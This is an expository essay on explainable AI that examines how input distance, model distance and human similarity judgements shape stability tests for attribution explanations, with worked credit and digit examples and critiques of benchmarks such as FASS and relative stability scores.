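# Whose Notion of Similarity Should Govern Stability Requirements for AI Explanations

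## What a stability test measures and where similarity enters it

Machine-learning models sort loan applications, analyze medical scans and label photographs, but many compute their outputs from millions of learned numbers that nobody can interpret as reasons. Explainable AI is the branch of research that tries to supply those reasons, either after the fact or by building models that come with them. One common kind of explanation is the attribution, which scores each part of an input (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) by its influence on the model's output. One of several standards researchers apply to attributions is the stability requirement, under which inputs counted as similar must receive explanations counted as similar.

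Whoever designs a stability test has to decide which inputs count as similar, and there are at least three ways to measure this. The input distance, d_X, is the distance between the raw inputs, for instance between their pixel values. The model distance, d_M, is the distance between the model's internal representations of the inputs or between its outputs. Human dissimilarity, d_H, is how different people judge the inputs to be for a stated purpose. Two inputs can be similar by one measure but not by another, so an explanation may pass a test that uses one measure and fail a test that uses another. Below, d without a subscript stands for whichever measure a test uses.

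### Three ways to compute an attribution

When a classifier labels a photograph "dog", it computes a score for that label. The gradient of the score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed the gradient for every pixel in a single backward pass through the network and drew the absolute values as a picture. Bright spots mark the pixels where a small change would affect the score most, and they expected these pixels to lie on the object.

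LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs no access to the model's internals. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates it with a model that predicts flu from a patient's record. LIME makes many altered copies of the record with some entries removed, collects the model's prediction for each copy, and fits a simple weighted sum to those predictions. The weights are the attribution. In this example, sneezing and headache count towards flu, and "no fatigue" counts against it. Copies close to the original influence the fit more than distant ones, so LIME already contains a notion of similarity before anyone tests its stability. The paper suggests cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors, for text, and Euclidean distance for images.

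*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) starts from a late layer of an image network, which holds a stack of coarse maps. Each map records where in the picture a learned pattern appeared. The method weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps together and sets negative values to zero. The result is a heat map, 14 by 14 cells in the networks the paper describes. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the heat map for "tiger cat" covers the cat and the heat map for "boxer" covers the dog.

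*A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (Akhtar, 2023) groups these methods by whether they carry gradients back to the input, only query the model, or read the activity of its neurons. These differences hardly matter for a stability test, because each method returns a list of numbers and the test can subtract one list from another.

### The demand and two ways to score it

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, write that "similar inputs should give rise to similar explanations". They argue that an explanation valid at one point should stay roughly constant nearby, and that anyone using it as a simple replacement for the model around that point needs it to hold there. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, argue that people apply an explanation to other inputs they perceive as similar, and go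 wrong when it does not transfer. For example, a rejected loan applicant might pass on the bank's reasons to a friend with nearly the same finances. This second argument concerns similarity as people perceive it, but researchers compute stability scores without consulting people.

Write e(x) for the explanation of input x, and d_E for the explanation distance, meaning how different two explanations are counted as being. The local Lipschitz score of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola is then

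L̂(x) = the largest value of d_E(e(x), e(x′)) / d(x, x′), over all x′ within ε of x.

The stability score is the largest ratio of change in the explanation to change in the input, taken over every neighbour x′ within a small radius ε of the input. A score of 3 means that for at least one neighbour, the explanation changed three times as much as the input did. A pass mark can be set as a Lipschitz bound L, the largest ratio allowed. The score is local because there is no reason to expect very distant inputs to share an explanation.

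A neighbourhood usually holds infinitely many points, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched it with an optimiser, with a limit of 200 evaluations per input (40 for LIME and 40 for SHAP, an attribution method based on game theory). Small changes make little sense for categorical data, so for COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants and their predicted risk of reoffending, they compared only real cases from a test set of about 600.

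Their tests showed poor stability in the explainers. In one photograph of a bull mastiff, they found a perturbation that the eye can hardly detect and that moved the model's confidence only in the fourth decimal place (0.7308 against 0.7307), but the gradient map changed drastically. On handwritten digits, the explanations from every method they tried shifted under tiny perturbations, LIME's most of all. They set no passing score because they held that no single value is ideal, and they used the scores only to compare methods.

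Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, leave out the division:

max-sensitivity(x, r) = the largest value of d_E(e(x), e(x′)), over all x′ within r of x.

If the local Lipschitz score over a radius r is L, max-sensitivity is at most L times r. But a low max-sensitivity does not guarantee a low Lipschitz score, since the explanation can still jump abruptly inside the radius. Yeh and colleagues preferred max-sensitivity because random sampling estimates it well and it stays finite as long as the attribution scores are bounded. The Lipschitz ratio, by contrast, can grow without limit for gradient explanations of many common networks, whose slopes change suddenly from one region to the next. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, defines max-sensitivity in the same form and counts it as standard.

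### What the formulas leave open

Both formulas require three choices: which neighbours to compare, how to measure distance between inputs, and how to measure distance between explanations. Even within one experiment, the distance used to select neighbours can differ from the one used in the formula. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola define the neighbourhood as a ball, but in their experiments they searched a box, in which no single coordinate moves by more than 0.1, because a box is easier to search. They used Euclidean distance in the ratio. *MESD* (2026), which proposes a measure of fairness in explanations, makes neighbours by adding random noise to an input and masking some of its features. It then averages 1/(1 + d_E) over them, where d_E is the Euclidean distance between explanations. This formula contains no input distance, so the method of making neighbours alone determines which inputs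 count as similar. Other measures could also replace Euclidean distance for d_E, such as one that compares only the ranking of the features.

The usual choice for d is a metric, a distance that obeys three rules:

- It is zero only between identical things.
- It is the same in both directions.
- It obeys the triangle inequality: the distance from a to c is never more than the distance from a to b plus the distance from b to c.

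A stability test relies on each of these rules. Without the first, the Lipschitz ratio could divide by zero for two different inputs. The second ensures that the distance between two inputs is the same whichever is explained first. The third ensures that two inputs close to a common neighbour are not far from each other. Human judgements of dissimilarity need not follow any of these rules. Euclidean distance follows all of them, but so do infinitely many other distances, and the rules don't determine which one to use.

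A small credit example shows how much the choice matters. A lender's model uses two columns, annual income and number of missed payments. Applicant x has (£30,000, 0), applicant y has (£30,000, 1) and applicant z has (£31,000, 0). The attributions, with the score for income first, are (0.60, 0.40) for x, (0.20, 0.80) for y and (0.58, 0.42) for z. The Euclidean distance between the explanations is 0.57 for x and y, and 0.028 for x and z.

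| Pair | d_E | d in raw units | Ratio | d after rescaling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | 0.57 | 1 | 0.57 | 5 | 0.11 |
| x and z | 0.028 | 1,000 | 0.00003 | 0.1 | 0.28 |

In raw units, one pound counts for as much as one missed payment. A raise of £1,000 therefore puts z a thousand times further from x than y is, which no lender would accept. Suppose instead that £10,000 counts as 1 unit and a missed payment as 5. Then y is further from x than z is. With a bound of L = 0.2, the pair x and y fails the test under the raw distance but passes under the rescaled one, and the results are reversed for x and z. The model and its explanations are the same in both tests, and both distances are metrics.

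Max-sensitivity also depends on how the features are scaled. With a radius of 10 in raw units, the test includes y but not z, and the score is at least 0.57. With a radius of 1 after rescaling, it includes z but not y, so it misses the large change in explanation at y. The rescaling equates one missed payment with £50,000 of income, but another lender could reasonably choose a different figure.

Experimenters routinely make such decisions, often while preparing the data. In a second paper, *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) rescaled several standard datasets by the mean and variance of each column, and scaled the number of prior offences in COMPAS to between 0 and 1. After the first step, a column's spread in the data determines how much a change in it counts. For a model of their own design, they also divided by the distance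 between its learned concepts. Later "relative stability" measures extended this early use of model distance to a model's internal representations and outputs.

### Stable, faithful and repeatable

If the lender switched to an explainer that returned (0.50, 0.50) for every applicant, all explanation distances and ratios would fall to zero, whatever the units or metric. In *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) point out that an explainer that always gives the same explanation is perfectly stable, however wrong it is. Yeh and colleagues likewise note that a constant explanation is optimal for max-sensitivity. A good stability score is therefore no evidence of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reports what the model relied on.

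A faithful explanation can also be unstable. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree whose first split separates two inputs that differ only in one feature, which is 2.99 in the first and 3.01 in the second. The tree may then use entirely different features for each input, and a correct explainer has to report that. If the two explanations differ by 0.5, the Lipschitz ratio is 25. For this reason, Laugel and colleagues complain that the score cannot distinguish a fault in the explainer from ordinary variation in the model's decision boundary. In the credit example, the large shift between x and y may accurately reflect how the model responds to a missed payment.

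*ExSum* concludes that robustness generally conflicts with correctness. The experiments of Yeh and colleagues suggest a milder conflict. They measured infidelity as the average squared gap between the change in output that an attribution implies when the input is perturbed and the change that actually occurs. They then smoothed each explanation by averaging it over noisy copies of the input. For plain gradients on handwritten digits, smoothing cut max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On small colour photographs, however, smoothing a gradient-based explanation left its max-sensitivity at 1.15 and lowered infidelity only from 15.99 to 13.94.

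The tree and digit examples are compatible because smoothing helps where the explainer varies more than the model, but misrepresents the model where the model itself switches from one rule to another. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* makes nearly the same distinction, between fidelity at the point itself and fidelity averaged over the area around it.

In this literature, "stability" can also mean agreement between repeated runs on one input. LIME draws its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same patient can return different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats this as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) tests this kind of stability by estimating how each feature's score spreads out over many runs and measuring how far the spreads of different features overlap. Less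 overlap means a more reliable ranking. This test uses a single input, so it needs no notion of similarity. Randomness can still affect tests that compare similar inputs. If a second run on applicant x returned (0.58, 0.42), it would match the explanation of z exactly, and the ratio of 0.28 that made the pair fail after rescaling might be due entirely to sampling noise.

### How many definitions of "similar" are in use

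Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, collected 362 publications that propose ways to evaluate explanations without human participants, and sorted the proposals into 41 groups. They keep the three properties apart under the names Fidelity (faithfulness), Continuity (stability across similar inputs) and Consistency (agreement between repeated evaluations). The local Lipschitz score and max-sensitivity both fall in a group called Neighborhood Continuity, which has 19 references. What mainly separates the proposals in that group, by their account, is how each defines "similar instances". The entry in the online catalogue, which DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, hosts, lists these definitions among others:

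- inputs within a fixed radius, or the k nearest neighbours, whatever their distance;
- inputs to which the model gives the same label;
- altered copies of the input, with a limit on the size of the change;
- altered copies made by rules specific to the domain;
- altered copies that leave the model's prediction unchanged, or that keep its logits (the raw class scores behind the prediction) close to the original.

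Some measures divide by distance in the model's activations instead of distance between inputs. Researchers are still adding measures, and *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) proposes one based on the closeness of logits.

The three loan applicants show how much these definitions differ. With k = 1, the nearest neighbour of x is y in raw units and z after rescaling. If the model approves x and z but declines y, a same-label rule removes y from the comparison, and with it the only large change in explanation. A fixed radius can include y, z, both or neither.

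None of the listed definitions involves asking people which inputs they find similar, partly because the review excluded evaluation with human participants. The domain-specific rules come closest, because someone who knows the field has to write down which changes leave a case essentially the same.

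## Distance between raw inputs

The ε-ball around an input x is the set of all inputs x′ with d_X(x, x′) ≤ ε. For an image, what the ball contains depends on how d_X combines the changes to individual pixels. Three versions are common:

- L0 counts the pixels that changed.
- L2 is Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared changes.
- L∞ is the largest change to any one pixel.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L∞ ball of radius 0.02 allows every pixel's value to change by up to 0.02, about five of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

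The ball became the default mostly because it is convenient. Computing the distance takes one subtraction per pixel and no human judges. Euclidean distance is also differentiable, so an optimiser can follow gradients when it searches for the worst neighbour. Under L∞, the optimiser only has to clip each pixel to its allowed range to stay inside the ball. If ε is small enough, nobody can see the difference between x and x′, which makes it hard to justify two different explanations.

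Researchers still routinely use the small ball. *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes a new attribution method, reports a max-sensitivity score from ten random perturbations that move each pixel by at most 0.02. Despite its name, this score is closer to the Lipschitz score than to the max-sensitivity of Yeh and colleagues, because its formula divides by the size of the perturbation.

### Different explanations for indistinguishable pictures

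In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) used the L∞ ball to measure how much an explanation can change while the picture looks the same and keeps its label. They took 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly and computed attributions with plain gradients, integrated gradients (which adds up gradients along a path from a reference image to the photograph) and DeepLIFT (which traces the difference from a reference image back through the network). After random changes of 8 brightness levels per pixel, the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels overlapped with the original 1,000 by less than 30% on average.

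Changes chosen to disturb the explanation did far more damage. In one photograph of a truck, the highlighted area moved to a cloud above the truck. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disturb. These changes also disturbed influence functions, which explain a prediction by scoring the training images that contributed to it. On 200 pictures of roses and sunflowers, only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five after a chosen change of 8 levels.

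A gradient map measures how sensitive the network is at one exact input. Both maps did this correctly, but the network's sensitivities differed between two pictures that look identical. Ghorbani and colleagues traced this difference to the curvature of the network's response and to the number of pixels, since many invisible changes can add up to a large effect. They did not conclude that the attribution methods were broken. *Rethinking Robustness* objects to current stability tests for a related reason, arguing that a test should reveal the weaknesses of the attribution method and not those of the network. However, the source of the fault may not matter to someone acting on the explanation. A doctor who uses a heat map to choose a biopsy site would choose a different site for each picture, whether the fault lay in the method or the network.

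### Why no radius works

The ball handles invisible changes more easily than visible ones. Handwritten digits, drawn in white (1) on black (0) on a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, show why. If a vertical stroke 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide moves one pixel to the right, 20 pixels go dark and 20 light up. The digit is the same, but the Euclidean distance is √40, or about 6.3. Adding a stroke of nine pixels that closes a 3 into an 8 produces a smaller distance, √9, or 3.

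| Change | L0 | L2 | L∞ | Same digit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift a 20-pixel stroke by one pixel | 40 | 6.3 | 1 | Yes |
| Add 9 pixels that turn a 3 into an 8 | 9 | 3 | 1 | No |
| Change every pixel by 0.1 | 784 | 2.8 | 0.1 | Yes |

A Euclidean ball large enough to include the shifted image also includes the 8. The same is true of an L0 ball, and L∞ gives both changes the same distance. Dividing the change in the explanation by the distance between the inputs doesn't help either. A Lipschitz bound of 0.1 lets the explanation change by 0.63 when the stroke moves but by only 0.3 when the 3 becomes an 8, so the test is stricter for the change that better justifies a different explanation.

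Photographs have the same problem. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes that a slight rotation or shift, which people hardly notice, can put a photograph a large distance from the original, while removing a few important edges can change what people see yet leave the distance small.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, turned this observation into a general argument about classifiers. A classifier can be too sensitive, changing its label when people see the same thing, or too invariant, keeping its label when people see something else. They call a distance aligned with human labels if every input is closer to all inputs with its own label than to any input with a different one. If the distance is not aligned around some image x, then some image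 with the same label as x lies further away than ε*, the distance from x to the nearest image that people label differently. A classifier trained to keep its label within a radius up to ε* may still get that image wrong, while one trained with a larger radius learns to ignore a change that alters the label people give.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding an aligned distance is as hard as the classification task itself. Anyone with such a distance could label every new image of a digit correctly by comparing it with one labelled example of each digit and choosing the nearest.

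They also tested the argument on people. They altered handwritten digits within an L∞ radius of 0.4 and showed them to 40 volunteers, counting a label as changed when at least 70% agreed on a new one. An automated procedure changed the labels of 37 out of 100 digits, and editing by hand changed 44 out of 50. They then ran the altered digits through a classifier mathematically proven to be at least 87% accurate on the test set under any change within that radius. It agreed with the volunteers on 63% of the automated examples and 12% of the handmade ones. The proof was valid, but it relied on the assumption that no change within that radius alters which digit the image shows.

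*FRInGe* uses a radius of 0.02, one twentieth of 0.4, and nobody could turn a 3 into an 8 by changing pixel values that little. But a radius that small also excludes the shifted stroke and nearly everything else that people would call similar. The problem also affects photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, which changed the image by a Euclidean distance of 19. Random noise of exactly the same size, spread over the whole picture, was imperceptible.

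Their argument concerns labels, but it also applies to explanations. The nine added pixels distinguish the 8 from a 3, so a faithful attribution for a competent classifier should give them weight. If both digits are in the ball, the test penalises the explainer for giving them that weight. A smaller ball can exclude the 8, but then a good score is no evidence that the explanation follows the stroke when it moves.

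### Filtering by prediction, and the FASS benchmark

One safeguard, used by Ghorbani and colleagues, is to compare only pairs of inputs for which the model's prediction stays the same. The 3 and the 8 still pass this filter if the model gives both the same label despite the extra stroke. The classifier with the proof gave 96 of the 100 automatically altered digits their original label, so the filter would have kept nearly all of those pairs.

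Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, built a benchmark (FASS) around this filter. Instead of sampling from a small ball, they chose five changes that occur when people take, store and send pictures:

- rotation by 15 degrees
- a horizontal shift of 20 pixels
- an increase in brightness by half
- random noise with a standard deviation of 0.15
- JPEG compression at quality 40

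They applied each change at this one strength to about 70,000 images from three datasets: ImageNet, COCO (everyday scenes with several objects) and CIFAR-10 (very small images in ten classes). With four networks and four attribution methods, they tested 240 conditions in total. For each pair that passed the filter, they computed the structural similarity of the two maps (a patch-by-patch comparison), their rank correlation and the overlap of their 100 highest entries. The FASS score is the plain average of the three.

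| Method | Structure (ImageNet) | Rank (ImageNet) | Top-100 overlap (ImageNet) | FASS, ImageNet | FASS, CIFAR-10 | FASS, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | 0.722 | 0.717 | 0.671 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | 0.457 | 0.540 | 0.444 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 | 0.429 | 0.494 | 0.426 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.332 | 0.368 | 0.320 |

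The rank scores look better than they are because Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar rescaled the correlation to run from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 therefore means no correlation, and the 0.603 for integrated gradients corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.21. Grad-CAM does best on every score, which they attribute to its coarse maps, 7 by 7 cells before enlargement, smoothing over small disturbances.

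Without LIME, FASS scores averaged 0.497 for rotation and shifts, 0.557 for brightness and noise, and 0.576 for compression. Very few shifted or brightened pairs passed the filter, so the 0.06 gap between the first two figures mainly reflects the difference between rotation and noise. The paper acknowledges this, and concludes that benchmarks that use only noise overestimate the robustness of attributions.

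That conclusion is doubtful, because the paper describes no step that turns the second map back before comparing it with the first. A rotation of 15 degrees moves a pixel 50 pixels from the centre by about 13 pixels. If the explainer highlighted a dog's ear in both pictures, the highlighted pixels would no longer coincide, and the pair would score as unstable. A map that stayed fixed while the picture turned would get a perfect score. Misalignment also affects coarse maps less, which may explain some of Grad-CAM's lead. Each Grad-CAM cell is 32 pixels wide in the enlarged map, so a shift of 13 pixels disturbs the map much less than it would disturb a map with a separate score for each pixel.

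The reported filter pass rates for pairs raise further doubts because they can't all describe the same conditions. By type of change, the rates averaged 34.5% for noise, 30.9% for rotation, and 1% or less for each of the other three. By dataset, they averaged 63.3% for ImageNet, 28.9% for COCO and 11.5% for CIFAR-10. But the highest rates given for any network and dataset are 94.4% for noise, 88.1% for rotation, 11.7% for compression, 9.0% for brightness and 0.6% for shifts. These average 40.8%, so no dataset could reach 63.3%. The paper also states that at least 553 pairs survived in every condition, but 0.6% of the 40,000 ImageNet pictures is 240. And Grad-CAM's ImageNet average of 0.722 is below the 0.790 reported for its lowest-scoring network.

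On COCO, the labels that the filter requires to stay the same may be close to arbitrary, because Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar replaced each network's final layer with a new 80-output layer and did no fine-tuning on the dataset. They also mention that the filter ignores confidence, so a pair passes even if the model goes from near certainty to a guess. Filtering by prediction and reporting how many pairs pass are sensible, but the comparison of rotation with noise needs to be redone with realigned maps and on the same images.

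### Invariance and equivariance

The trouble with rotation disappears if the test specifies in advance how an explanation should respond to it. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, start from models whose output stays exactly the same under some known group of transformations. Write gx for the input x after a transformation g, so that f(gx) = f(x) for the model f. An explanation e can then respond in either of two correct ways:

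- Invariance: e(gx) = e(x). The explanation stays the same.
- Equivariance: e(gx) = g e(x). The explanation undergoes the same transformation as the input.

For example, a model may classify a heartbeat recording as abnormal regardless of where the beat falls in the time window. If the recording shifts, the most influential training examples should stay the same (invariance), and the highlighted part of the signal should shift with it (equivariance). The score is the average cosine similarity, over all the transformations, between the explanation of the transformed input and the explanation that invariance or equivariance requires, and a perfect score is 1.

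Suppose the attribution for the shifted digit stroke is spread evenly over the stroke's 20 pixels, both before and after the move. The two maps have no highlighted pixel in common, so their cosine similarity is 0 when they are compared pixel by pixel. If the first map is shifted by one pixel before the comparison, the cosine similarity is 1. Neither calculation uses the input distance of 6.3.

This test also helps with the question of blame that Ghorbani and colleagues raised. If the model treats x and gx exactly alike, a score below 1 can't come from the model's predictions. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that common attribution methods are equivariant when the transformation only rearranges the parts of the input and leaves any reference input, such as an all-black image, unchanged. GradientSHAP uses random reference inputs and has no such guarantee. In one of their examples, a model gave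 a T-shirt exactly the same probability before and after a shift, but the GradientSHAP maps looked quite different. The lowest cosine among the worst cases they show from that dataset was 0.06.

The guarantees weaken when the model is only approximately invariant. As one image network trained, its predictions stayed almost invariant while the equivariance of its gradients fell sharply. On photographs from outside this network's training data, under quarter turns and reflections, integrated gradients scored 0.87, DeepLIFT 0.85 and GradientSHAP 0.81. Crabbé and van der Schaar left out 45-degree rotations because resampling the picture creates artefacts. The 15-degree rotation in FASS has the same problem.

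They also checked whether testing stability within a small ball around the input already measures equivariance. On 1,000 heartbeat recordings, they compared equivariance with max-sensitivity at a radius of 0.02, the default in Captum, a widely used attribution library. If the two tests agreed, the correlation would be close to −1, because a good explanation has low sensitivity and high equivariance. It ranged from −0.23 to −0.62, depending on the attribution method. An explanation that withstands small noise may therefore still fail to shift when the signal does.

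If an explanation should be invariant but isn't, the user can make it invariant by averaging it over every transformed copy of the input. Transforming the input again only reorders the copies, so the mean stays the same. Crabbé and van der Schaar still prefer methods that are invariant by design, because the mean describes a whole family of equivalent inputs rather than the single input being explained. *DAVE* (2026) averages over small spatial transformations to make attribution maps equivariant, which suppresses grid patterns caused by how vision transformers cut a picture into patches.

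Newer methods improve on plain gradients but don't reach perfect scores. *HiLRP* (2026) reports a rank correlation of about 0.90 between maps of shifted pictures on one vision transformer, compared with 0.41 to 0.61 for a gradient map. In *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) retrain the model so that it relies on corresponding regions before and after a flip or rotation. On one transformer, this raised attribution stability from 0.14 to 0.27 and lowered accuracy by 0.28 percentage points. They warn that matching maps prove little if the maps are unfaithful, and give Grad-CAM as an example.

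Someone still has to list the transformations, and the right list depends on the task. Turning an image upside down doesn't change whether it shows a T-shirt, but it can turn a 6 into a 9. The list can also reflect how the model works more than what people consider similar. For film reviews, Crabbé and van der Schaar used a model that ignores word order, so "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" count as equivalent. Treating them as equivalent is right when testing an explanation of that model, although readers wouldn't consider the two phrases similar. Their framework also excludes tabular data, where there is usually nothing to shift or rotate, so it can't help with the loan applicants.

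### Neighbours from the data manifold

For tabular data, one remedy is to compare an input only with plausible neighbours. Real records occupy a small and often curved part of the space of possible inputs, called the data manifold. Adding random noise to a record easily moves it off the manifold, for example by lowering a person's age without shortening their career. The training data contains no such records, so the model's behaviour on them may be a poor guide to its behaviour on real ones.

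Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, generate neighbours from other records. They sort the data into clusters of about ten records and represent each cluster by its medoid, the most central record. To make a neighbour of x, they find its cluster, pick one of the nearest other medoids at random, and move each numerical value a small fraction of the way (5% by default) towards that medoid. Categories switch to the medoid's value with a small probability. They tune the procedure so that, on average, the model's prediction stays the same for at least 95% of neighbours, and they discard the rest. The stability score is the average rank correlation between the explanation of x and those of its remaining neighbours.

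The result is more plausible than random noise but not always realistic. Moving an applicant with an income of £30,000 and no missed payments 5% of the way towards one with £36,000 and two missed payments produces an applicant with an income of £30,300 and 0.1 missed payments.

No one knows the true stability of an explanation, so Vascotto and colleagues validated their scores indirectly. They trained three networks of similar accuracy on each of eight datasets and tested whether high stability scores identify the cases on which all three networks agree. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a case with agreement scores higher than a case without it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. One dataset dropped out because its networks never disagreed. With the better of two ways to combine explanations, medoid neighbours gave a higher AUC than random noise on five of the remaining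 seven datasets, by margins between 0.006 and 0.087. One of those five was ocean data, where the medoid AUC was only 0.52, close to guessing. Random noise gave a higher AUC on white wine (0.66 against 0.59) and on a census dataset of incomes (0.83 against 0.70).

This is modest support, and agreement between networks is only an indirect sign that an explanation is reliable. Vascotto and colleagues also found higher average stability with medoid neighbours, but they had already listed this as a property any good score must have, so it can't count as evidence for the method. *Assessing reliability of explanations in unbalanced datasets* (2025) applies the same kind of neighbourhood to frost forecasts, on the grounds that closeness alone can mislead when it ignores how the data are distributed.

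Estimating the manifold also relies on raw distance. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) estimates the local shape of the data from nearest neighbours in Euclidean distance, which it assumes approximates distance along the manifold over short ranges. Clustering records around medoids also requires a distance between records, and therefore a choice of units. Moreover, inputs can be plausible without being similar. The 3 and the 8 that differ by nine pixels are both plausible digits, so restricting the test to realistic inputs does not separate them.

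## Similarity read off the model itself

A stability test that divides the change in explanation by the raw distance between inputs gives a correct explainer a worse score wherever the model switches rules between two close inputs, as a decision tree can. In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) proposed dividing by the change inside the model instead. They object that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's score assumes a model behaves the same way on nearby inputs. To show that this can fail, they trained a small network on points arranged in circles and added noise to individual points. The network gave the noisy copies the same label as the originals, but for some copies its hidden layer responded much as it did to the other class. They argue that an explanation should vary between such points because the model's behaviour varies.

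### Relative stability

Write r(x) for the model's internal representation of x (the values that one of its layers computes) and s(x) for its logits. Agarwal and colleagues define three scores, each of which is the largest value of a ratio over the neighbours x′:

- Relative input stability: RIS(x) = max of ‖(e(x) − e(x′)) / e(x)‖ / max(‖(x − x′) / x‖, ε_min)
- Relative representation stability: RRS(x) = max of ‖(e(x) − e(x′)) / e(x)‖ / max(‖(r(x) − r(x′)) / r(x)‖, ε_min)
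- Relative output stability: ROS(x) = max of ‖(e(x) − e(x′)) / e(x)‖ / max(‖s(x) − s(x′)‖, ε_min)

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, and the divisions inside them run entry by entry. The numerator is the same in all three and combines the percentage changes in the features' scores into one number. Percentages make attribution methods comparable when their scores differ greatly in size. The denominators are the percentage change in the input, the percentage change in the representation and the plain change in the logits. The small constant ε_min keeps the denominators from reaching zero. The neighbours are slightly noisy copies of x that keep the model's label. Despite their names, all three scores measure instability, so lower is better.

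The three loan applicants show the effect. Suppose the lender's network has two hidden units, with values (2, 1) for x, (1, 4) for y and (2.1, 1) for z, and its approval logits are 2.0, 0.5 and 2.05, respectively.

| Pair | Change in explanation | Change in representation | Ratio for RRS | Change in logit | Ratio for ROS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | 1.20 | 3.04 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.80 |
| x and z | 0.060 | 0.050 | 1.20 | 0.05 | 1.20 |

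Both ratios are worse for x and z, whose explanations are almost identical, than for x and y. The missed payment changes the network's response greatly, so a large change in the explanation is appropriate. RIS is undefined for applicant x because its formula divides by the number of missed payments, which is 0.

Agarwal and colleagues also prove a link between the input and representation scores. If a layer never stretches the distance between two inputs by more than a factor of L₁, then

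RIS(x) ≤ L₁ × (‖x‖ / ‖r(x)‖) × RRS(x).

The proof starts from ‖r(x) − r(x′)‖ ≤ L₁‖x − x′‖, takes reciprocals, multiplies both sides by the change in the explanation and converts the distances into percentage changes, treating a percentage change as the length of the difference divided by the length of the original vector. The paper prints ‖x‖ / ‖r(x)‖ upside down, but its own steps give the fraction as written here. A layer that multiplies a single input by 0.1 confirms this, because RIS and RRS are then equal, while the printed constant would cap RIS at a hundredth of RRS. The bound means that a low representation score also limits the input score. The reverse does not hold, because a layer can map distinct inputs arbitrarily close together.

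Their experiments used three tables of personal data: German Credit (1,000 bank clients), COMPAS (18,876 defendants) and Adult (48,842 people, with income to predict). They trained a logistic regression and a network with one hidden layer of 100 units on each table, then explained 100 test cases and 50 noisy copies of each case. They compared six attribution methods and a control that returned random scores. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, had the best representation and output scores, 12.7% better than the other methods on average. No input score exceeded the bound as they computed it, which was on average 233% higher than the actual scores.

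These results are weak evidence that the new scores are better. The median RIS was always lower than the median RRS and ROS, but the three have different denominators, so their levels aren't comparable. SmoothGrad had an advantage because it averaged over noise with the same setting (0.05) that produced the neighbours. The network's representation came from the hidden layer before its activation function, the step that switches units on or off. Up to that point, each unit is a weighted sum of the inputs, so the distance between representations is still a distance between inputs, with weights that the network learned. Those weights determine how much a difference in income counts relative to a difference in missed payments, so the tester doesn't have to make an arbitrary choice. But this distance is a weak test of the case that motivated the scores, in which a network reaches the same label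 through different units.

### The argument from the model's viewpoint

The reasoning behind these scores has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An explanation is about the model, so it should change where the model treats inputs differently and stay the same where the model treats them alike.
2. Distances inside the model show which inputs it treats alike.
3. Those distances should therefore decide which inputs count as similar in a stability test.

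*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) contains an earlier version of the idea, the "Prediction Assumption", which holds that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. This presupposes that someone has identified the similar inputs. Agarwal and colleagues' method does too, because they choose neighbours by adding small noise to the raw input and use model distance only when they compute the ratio. Their comparison therefore excludes a digit whose stroke has moved by one pixel, no matter how similarly the network responds to it and the original.

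Premise 1 follows from the demand for faithfulness, but it needs a qualification for heat maps. When a digit shifts within an image, a correct map must shift with it, even if the network's response stays the same. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore realign the maps before comparing them. Without this step, even a faultless explainer would get a very large representation score.

Premise 2 is more doubtful. Two applicants can have the same logit for different reasons, one because of a low income and the other because of missed payments. If both entered the same test, the output score would be the difference between their explanations divided by ε_min, so any difference would count as a severe fault.

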